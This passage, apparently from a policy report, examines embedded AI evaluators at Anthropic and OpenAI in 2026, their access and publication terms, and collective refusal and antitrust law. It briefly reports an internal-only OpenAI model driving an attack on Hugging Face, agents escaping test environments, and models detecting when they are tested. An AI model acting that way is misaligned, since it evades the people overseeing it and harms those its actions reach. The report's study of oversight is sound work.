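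Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes it, that promise is much looser, since a company could keep it by hiring a firm to test one finished model.

### What the evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum answered the executives on 18 September with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation groups. They set out five conditions for a credible arrangement:

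1. The evaluator is independent. The lab does not own or govern it or give it other significant business, no payment depends on what it finds, and it has full editorial control.
2. The lab embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
3. The evaluator can publish its methods, findings, access and terms. The lab gets a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The evaluator can speak directly to the lab's board.
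4. The lab cannot retaliate over unwelcome findings, for example with a lawsuit, and the evaluator's funding would survive a dispute.
5. The evaluator has the same access as the senior employees who assess comparable risks, including private conversations with staff. Customers' data is an exception.

The letter cites the Forum's AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, as an example of how to write such terms down. It counts METR's joint report of May 2026 among the early uses of AEF-1, even though companies could have left that project without the public finding out. Evaluators seem to use the standard mainly as a common format for disclosing their terms, which they can do honestly even when the terms are poor.

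The letter did not commit its signatories to refusing work that fell short of its five conditions. They signed as individuals, and the conditions describe what labs and evaluators should do without saying what happens if a lab declines. The letter therefore gave labs little reason to fear losing the evaluators' help. The chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, all signed. Eight weeks later, Transluce announced an agreement with OpenAI. By Transluce's own account, the agreement did not provide the access called for in the fifth condition.

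Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and a tester who receives only the model cannot see them. Models are also increasingly able to detect when someone is testing them. Apollo concludes that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's.

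METR's position, published on 14 October, focused on redactions: it wanted the right to say whether a company had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. In May, METR had not mentioned some redactions. Also on 14 October, it proposed a way to assess how well a lab monitors its own AI agents, and OpenAI later preliminarily agreed to such an assessment.

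### What the evaluators got

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced four on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Agreement | Staff and time | Subject | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Employee-like use of internal tools, with company equipment and workspace | Anthropic can remove non-public information but cannot veto a report |
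| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, including versions saved during training, with training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
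| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The models' internal workings | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

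OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Transluce, like METR, takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of its terms. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what it was refused and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can halt a release and will receive the full, unredacted private report.

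The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. An internal-only model drove the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found early signs of another such incident in an internal-only model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Apollo got a similar right to describe its limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot.

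The next table compares the agreements with the Forum's five conditions. The verdicts are judgements based on the terms the evaluators and companies have described.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | The four agreements at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Mostly met, since METR takes no payment and Anthropic has no veto | Mostly met for METR and Transluce, less clear for Apollo, and doubtful for Goodfire, whose work resembles a contractor's |
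| Several evaluators, free to disagree | Partly met, because Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish | Mostly met, with four organisations examining different subjects |
| Openness | Partly met, because METR can disclose redactions but Anthropic can make a great many | Partly met, with the weakest terms for Transluce's work on internal models |
| Protection from retaliation | Not clearly met, since the access depends on Anthropic's goodwill | Not met in Transluce's terms, which provide only a route of appeal, and unclear for the others |
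| An employee's access | Largely met | Not met |

### METR's first reports from inside Anthropic

Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR published two documents that show how the terms work in practice. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table was difficult to compile because describing some of the redactions would have revealed the redacted information.

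EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) described Anthropic's power to redact "certain sensitive findings". In METR's first assessment, the redactions covered most of the best evidence. Anthropic didn't necessarily abuse this power, since the Forum's own conditions allow redactions to protect intellectual property, and a way to speed up research would be very valuable to a rival. But when the same information is both a safety concern and a trade secret, a rule that permits redaction for good reasons can still leave the public with very little evidence.

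Because METR had the right to disclose redactions, readers at least knew what they were missing. Without that right, METR would have published the same conclusions with less support, and readers might have thought it had little evidence.

The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is the better test of independence. METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July had posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then, and so publicly disagreed with Anthropic about one of its own safety triggers. METR had criticised Anthropic's arguments before, but a dispute over whether the company has reached a threshold could affect what it is supposed to do next.

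NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that METR's assessment raised concerns about how close the top companies are to having AI build its own successors, and that some people have called for new regulation in response.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Altman had promised outside evaluators employee-like access, but Transluce states that its own access is not comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements and praised the choice of evaluators, but judged that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the stronger pledge of 12 September.

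Much of the criticism was about evaluators' access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI gives Apollo a list of approved employees. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

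Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records, if it has access to them. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

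This rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken, and a company shouldn't have to answer in public for every casual remark. But the Hugging Face incident shows what evaluators may miss under it. Some OpenAI employees saw the warning signs in late May, and the leaders responsible for the July response did not understand them. An evaluator who could read internal messages or talk freely to engineers might have connected the warning signs to the incident. An evaluator who mostly meets approved employees is less likely to do so, and employees may not start a conversation if they know the company must be told about it.

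OpenAI has also fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The overlap does not prove retaliation, but the firings could still make other employees more careful about what they tell outsiders. The Forum's fourth condition would protect only the evaluators.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

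These are fair points about a pilot programme, and the access is much better than METR had in June. But they don't resolve the complaint about the promise, since Anthropic had offered more a month earlier without an industry standard. The follow-up with Transluce planned for early 2027 would be a better answer, if it happens. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed to aim for broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

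### Whether METR can check Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement drew a more basic objection before it began. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too close to the company, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away.

Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. Gyges suspects that calling such an arrangement a check could be an attempt to avoid real oversight.

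METR's November review, which suggested that Anthropic had missed its own warning threshold, is the best answer to the first point. An evaluator that only wanted to please its friends would not have suggested this. One public disagreement doesn't settle the matter, because social ties may affect which questions people think of asking, and a report wouldn't show that. Still, the disagreement is more than critics of the arrangement had reason to expect in September.

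The objection about staffing is harder to dismiss. Six people can study one or two questions well. In August, three people had more material than they could read, so they had to rely on AI assistants they considered unreliable. METR can hire more staff with the money it raised in 2026, though few people have the necessary skills and the labs compete for them. Involving other organisations would also help, but Anthropic's other evaluators have less access.

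Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority. Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors omits their legal authority, which prevents a bank from sending them away. How much this matters depends on whether a check must be able to stop a dangerous project, which METR cannot do, or only make concealment harder. METR has already done the latter to some extent, and ending its access would publicly signal that something was wrong. Supporters of embedding mostly accept this limit. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls embedded evaluations a complement to wider outside oversight, and Transluce says they cannot replace it.

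### Why access improved

The Hugging Face incident is the most obvious cause. The timing supports this, since OpenAI invited METR in eight days after admitting its role in the incident, while people across the industry were demanding answers. OpenAI offered evidence about its internal models in detail that outside testers had rarely seen. It called the incident a "warning shot". Outsiders' cooperation became more valuable to the company because fewer people would now take its word that its agents were under control.

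The attack on Hugging Face cannot fully explain the agreements, because the agents involved were OpenAI's, yet Anthropic moved first, in September. Anthropic had already let a METR employee attack its monitoring systems in March, and four companies had shown METR their internal models before the joint report in May. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had also reported agents escaping their test environments, so it had some reason of its own to worry. Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down, which suggests that Anthropic wanted them partly so that it could trust its rivals.

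Rivalry best explains the speed of the September promises. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter links to X posts by all five executives, and each post's identification number records when it went up. Amodei posted first, and the others followed within about 30 hours of his post: Musk after one hour, Altman after two and a half, Hassabis after nine and Nadella after about 30. Altman can hardly have worked out the terms of a new programme in two and a half hours. The executives may have spoken beforehand, but Mowshowitz also reads Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's.

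OpenAI made its pledge quickly, which was easy to do before anyone had to write the contract. The company took two months to announce its agreements, and they were weaker than the pledge. Competition seems to have shaped the headline commitment, which anyone could compare with Anthropic's, much more than the rules about Slack and employee interviews.

Law played a smaller part. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the incident as an example. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that their draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the break-in. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on the government's order. Its duty to report incidents would not apply to structured testing, where this incident began. A company worried about the bill might still have volunteered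 for scrutiny, hoping to avoid something stricter.

The White House accord probably had more influence on the contracts, because OpenAI cites it as the commitment it is keeping. But the accord commits OpenAI to less than Altman promised. It may even have made it easier for OpenAI to fall short of his promise, by giving the company a weaker commitment to cite.

There is little sign that employees caused the change. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers called the company's conditions unacceptable, but only after OpenAI had announced them. Their criticism could still affect the terms of later assessments.

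The evaluators' conditions came too late to have prompted the promises, since the Forum published its letter six days after Altman's pledge. They are more likely to have influenced the contracts. METR, Apollo and Transluce all obtained the right to tell the public how a lab had limited their work, a right METR had lacked in its earliest evaluations and used only selectively in May. Apollo came closest to stating a condition in public when it called that right essential, but it did not say it would have refused to start without it.

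The evaluators did much worse on access, as the bargaining model would predict. Letting an evaluator say "OpenAI declined our request" can at most embarrass a lab, and the lab can avoid that by agreeing to the request. Opening internal messages or allowing publication about secret models could harm it far more. None of the evaluators is known to have threatened not to take part if refused either.

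Transluce will soon be able to test whether a firmer approach works. Its six-week pilot runs from early December into January, so it will have a public list of the requests OpenAI refused before the two sides settle the terms of the second assessment. It could then agree to return only if OpenAI lets it publish findings about internal-only models, perhaps after a fixed delay. OpenAI would have to weigh accepting that condition against losing an assessor it had already introduced to the public, and the other three organisations would have to decide whether to ask for the same.

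## Refusing together: Project Maven, threshold pledges and antitrust law

If all four of OpenAI's assessors insisted on the same terms, OpenAI would find it much harder to replace them than to replace Transluce alone. Google's employees acted together in this way in 2018 and made the company give up a military contract. Outside groups have less to withhold than employees do, and they may break US law if they agree to withhold their cooperation together.

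### Google's employees and Project Maven

Project Maven is an American military programme, begun in 2017, that uses machine learning to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Many Google employees learned early in 2018 that their company was working on it. They wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking Google to cancel the project and adopt a public policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build technology for war. About 4,000 employees, just under 5% of the workforce, eventually signed the letter, and about a dozen resigned.

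On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. She reportedly said the backlash had been terrible for Google, so the protest almost certainly influenced the decision. A week later Google published its AI principles. It promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The employees had won their first demand, except that the contract would run until it expired, and a narrower version of their second.

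Google could not easily replace its engineers, who were free to work for its competitors. They also knew more about the company than outsiders did, and could organise on its own message boards. The contract was small. Google told staff it was worth $9 million, though internal emails suggested that such work might grow to $250 million a year. In the bargaining model's terms, B was large, r was small and C was modest. An evaluator has less leverage because a lab can release a model without it. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had the same kind of leverage as Google's engineers when they threatened to leave unless Altman returned, so employees' leverage does not always favour caution.

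The protest changed what Google did but did not stop Project Maven. Other contractors took over, including Palantir, whose Maven contract had a ceiling of almost $1.3 billion by 2025.

In February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis and a colleague, James Manyika, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. That July the Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million, and similar contracts to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In December the Pentagon made Google's Gemini the first model on GenAI.mil, a platform for about three million military and civilian staff and contractors.

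The gain lasted less than seven years, partly because Google had written the policy and could change it without anyone's consent. The employees' bargaining position had also weakened. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Military work had also become more valuable, so Google had more to lose by keeping its promise. To keep the policy in place, the employees would have needed a binding contract or a credible threat to protest again.

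In 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Rivals Unite*, more than 30 employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's Jeff Dean, together filed a statement supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. They risked much less by signing it than they would have by refusing to work.

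### How a threshold pledge works

People who would join a large protest may stay out because they fear being left in a small one. A threshold pledge deals with this fear by having each person promise to act only if enough others make the same promise.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a researcher values taking part in a walkout that slows AI development at 50. Lost pay and career damage would subtract 20, leaving a net gain of 30. If too few colleagues join, the walkout achieves nothing and the researcher loses 40, because a lab can more easily fire a handful of people. If they sign a pledge that never takes effect, they lose 1, because the lab might find out. The researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that enough others will join.

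| Choice | Enough others join (20%) | Too few join (80%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk out without a pledge | +30 | −40 | −26 |
| Sign a threshold pledge | +30 | −1 | +5.2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the pledge, the researcher would need to be at least 57% confident of enough support before walking out, but with it, just over 3% is enough. The pledge may also make success more likely, since other researchers face the same choice.

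The example assumes the researcher wants to take part. Someone who cares only about the slowdown would do better to benefit from a walkout without joining it. For that person, signing helps only if the pledge would otherwise fall exactly one signature short, which is unlikely among hundreds of people. A threshold pledge therefore removes the fear of acting alone but not the temptation to let others act. Setting the threshold close to the number of eligible people makes each signature more important but also makes the threshold harder to reach.

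### The 2026 proposal for a walkout

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted online in 2026, applies the idea to the labs. Its author was partly inspired by biologists who gave up work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe. Under the proposed pledge, a researcher would stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months once at least N employees of each frontier lab had signed; the author leaves both numbers open. Signatories could take leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research.

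The author would begin with a survey asking lab employees whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, why not. If the answers were encouraging, organisers would build a secure website where people would sign with their real names and prove where they worked. The site would publish a running count for each lab, with the labs' names disguised, so that signatories could prepare as the threshold came closer. It would reveal who had signed only if the pledge took effect.

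Verification may be the hardest part. The author has not found a way to confirm that someone works at a lab without any risk of alerting the employer, and doubts that a work email address can ever be checked with complete safety. In the example above, if the risk of exposure raised the harm from a failed pledge from 1 to 10, the expected result of signing would be −2 and the researcher would do nothing. The survey raises similar problems, and the author expects it to need a university or other partner that can provide ethical review.

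The threshold is hard to meet because every lab has to reach it. The author's provisional list has seven: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each had an independent 80% chance of reaching N, the chance of all seven reaching it would be 0.8⁷, or about 21%. The real chances would not be independent, since a high count at one lab would encourage people at the others. But the staff of the least worried lab could still block the walkout, and one determined employer could stop it by frightening its own employees.

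Labs left out could catch up during a pause. One commenter estimated that the less careful labs were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need people at xAI to join. Chinese researchers might face government scrutiny and penalties worse than losing a job. Many researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, and those on H-1B work visas generally have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs.

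The same commenter suggested that progress might depend mostly on computing power and data, in which case a lab could manage without many of its researchers for a while. The author replied that labs are generally thought to still need them, but agreed that the researchers' influence may be shrinking. A walkout would put less pressure on labs as AI systems take over more of their research.

The author argues that the project would be useful even if the walkout never happened, because a public count of people willing to risk their jobs would be stronger evidence of concern than an ordinary open letter. This is plausible, since more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development but did not ask signatories to stop work. The author also suggests that a failed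 pledge would strengthen the case for regulation by showing that researchers are reluctant to act. But opponents of regulation could just as easily cite a low count as proof that the people who know AI best aren't very worried.

The proposal also demands nothing of the labs. The walkout would depend on how many colleagues signed, and it would end after a fixed period whatever the labs did. The Western scientists' second pledge against the Soviet Union also ended on a set date. A lab that saw the number of signatures rising would have no concession to offer. The organisers could change this by adding, for example, that the walkout would not begin if every lab first accepted outside evaluators with full access.

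### Data strikes

Users can also withhold their data from the labs. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (Vincent, 2026) describes three tactics involving data. In a data strike, people delete their data or stop a company from using it. In conscious data contribution, they give it to a competitor. In data poisoning, they supply misleading data, but Vincent considers this legally and ethically complicated and sets it aside.

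Switching chatbots is easy because most of what people would want to move is text, which they can export, and a capable AI system can help them do it. But a small group will hardly affect a general-purpose model by withdrawing ordinary data, because the training sets are enormous. Vincent expects more leverage from scarce data, especially the tests and judgements that only a few experts in a field can provide. Labs can respond by buying licensed data or generating synthetic data, which makes scarce data relatively more important. FrontierMath offered this leverage until its problems were handed over.

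Evidence of an effect on frontier labs is limited. In 2019 Vincent and two colleagues simulated data strikes against recommendation systems and found they could be effective, but those systems learn directly from each user's ratings. During the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave OpenAI's chatbot and claimed 1.5 million participants. Use of Anthropic's Claude seemed to surge at the same time. Vincent calls these "pretty noisy signals". The campaign's claimed total would be about 0.2% of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI had reported the previous October.

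OpenAI would also notice lost subscriptions long before it noticed missing training data. QuitGPT is therefore better evidence about consumer boycotts than about data strikes. A user who moves to a competitor also helps train that competitor's models. This may suit someone who trusts that company more, but it does nothing to slow AI development.

### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. An organisation acting alone has made no agreement, so it can usually refuse to deal with anyone it chooses. In *United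 States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court accepted that a business may also announce in advance the circumstances in which it will refuse.

A joint refusal to work can violate antitrust law even when it serves a good cause. In 1983, about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who regularly defended poor clients agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees, which were $30 an hour for work in court and $20 for work outside it. Within about two weeks, the city raised the rate to $35. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court accepted that higher fees might mean better representation for the poor. It still held the boycott illegal in itself, because competitors had agreed to withhold their services until the customer paid more.

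The Court had protected a different boycott in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). In 1966 black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, stopped shopping at white-owned businesses to demand racial equality, including desegregated public facilities. The merchants sued, and a state court ordered the boycotters to pay more than $1.25 million. The Supreme Court overturned the award, holding that the Constitution's guarantee of free speech protected the non-violent parts of the boycott. It later distinguished the lawyers' case because they wanted more money for themselves, while the residents wanted rights that the Constitution already promised to everyone.

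Safety is not an automatic defence either. A society of professional engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. One of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision may prevent courts from weighing AI safety against a loss of competition.

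Employees have more protection than competing businesses, since American law largely exempts ordinary strikes from antitrust rules. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that a federal law limiting injunctions against strikes applied even to dockworkers who refused to load goods for the Soviet Union to protest its invasion of Afghanistan. But researchers who walked out over AI policy could lose their jobs, and a court might not treat a walkout across seven companies as an ordinary strike.

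### How evaluators could coordinate

A joint refusal by evaluators would resemble the lawyers' boycott in that evaluators offer competing services, and the Mississippi boycott in that a demand for the right to publish would mainly benefit the public. METR could defend its participation more easily than most because it takes no payment from labs. Apollo or a commercial firm might find it harder to show that it had nothing to gain from a rule its competitors also followed. No court seems to have ruled on such a refusal, so the risks below are judgements based on the cases above.

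| What evaluators do | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each publishes its own terms and decides alone when to refuse work | Low |
| They write a model standard together, and each is free to depart from it | Fairly low |
| They promise one another to refuse any lab that won't let them publish | Uncertain |
| They promise one another to refuse any lab that pays less than an agreed fee | High |

A threshold pledge would reassure each evaluator that the others would refuse too, but a court would look for such mutual promises as proof of an agreement. Separately published policies are legally safer and could still be effective. If METR, Apollo and Transluce each announced that it would not begin an assessment without the right to disclose redactions, a lab that withheld that right would face three refusals, and each evaluator could see the others' terms. But none would have promised the others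 to keep its policy, so a lab could try to persuade one of them to make an exception.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of September 2026 avoided most of this risk because it did not commit anyone to refusing work. The medical editors went further in 2004 and jointly refused to publish unregistered trials. Their rule did not fix a price, and any author could meet it for free. Evaluators who want a joint rule would benefit from copying both features.

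Even a weak lawsuit can end a joint effort. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertising-industry group, had drawn up common standards for online content that advertisers should avoid. In August 2024 Elon Musk's company X sued the group's parent organisation and several advertisers, alleging an illegal boycott. The group shut down within days, saying the allegations had drained its resources. Evaluators could be vulnerable to a similar suit, because most are small nonprofits and successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

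### The lawsuit over a joint slowdown

Labs face a similar problem when they try to slow down together. According to Felstead, a joint pause could be one of the most useful safety measures available, but courts could easily see it as an agreement to restrict output. Whether a commitment counts as an agreement can depend on a small difference in its terms. In its charter, for example, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead thinks a promise only to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision, but assistance would require the other project's consent and so could create an agreement.

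On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law.

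Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on what executives said in public. The plaintiffs have no leaked documents or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver, and Altman answered that OpenAI need not wait for one. The plaintiffs present this exchange as evidence that both men knew the legal risk. A day later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that the company's joint work with two rivals, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had begun weeks earlier.

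The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies reached an agreement, since rivals can hold similar opinions without one. They must also show that subscribers lost something, which may be difficult while the models keep improving. The case seems to be at an early stage, with no known ruling on whether it can go ahead. If a court accepted that public statements can form an agreement, evaluators would need to be more careful about publicly urging one another to refuse a lab's terms.

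Labs are unlikely to get an antitrust exemption soon. Senators tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration has called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

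Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey also opposed an exemption, some because industries have often used safety as an excuse for limiting competition. Many wanted official guidance instead. One suggested that a standard-setting body could handle safety concerns under existing law. The Justice Department can also issue a business review letter, in which it tells organisations how it views a specific plan before they carry it out. The AI Evaluator Forum could request a letter about a rule that its members will refuse work unless they can disclose a lab's redactions. A favourable answer would make members less afraid to adopt the rule together, though it would not prevent private lawsuits. If the answer were unfavourable, each member could still adopt the rule alone.
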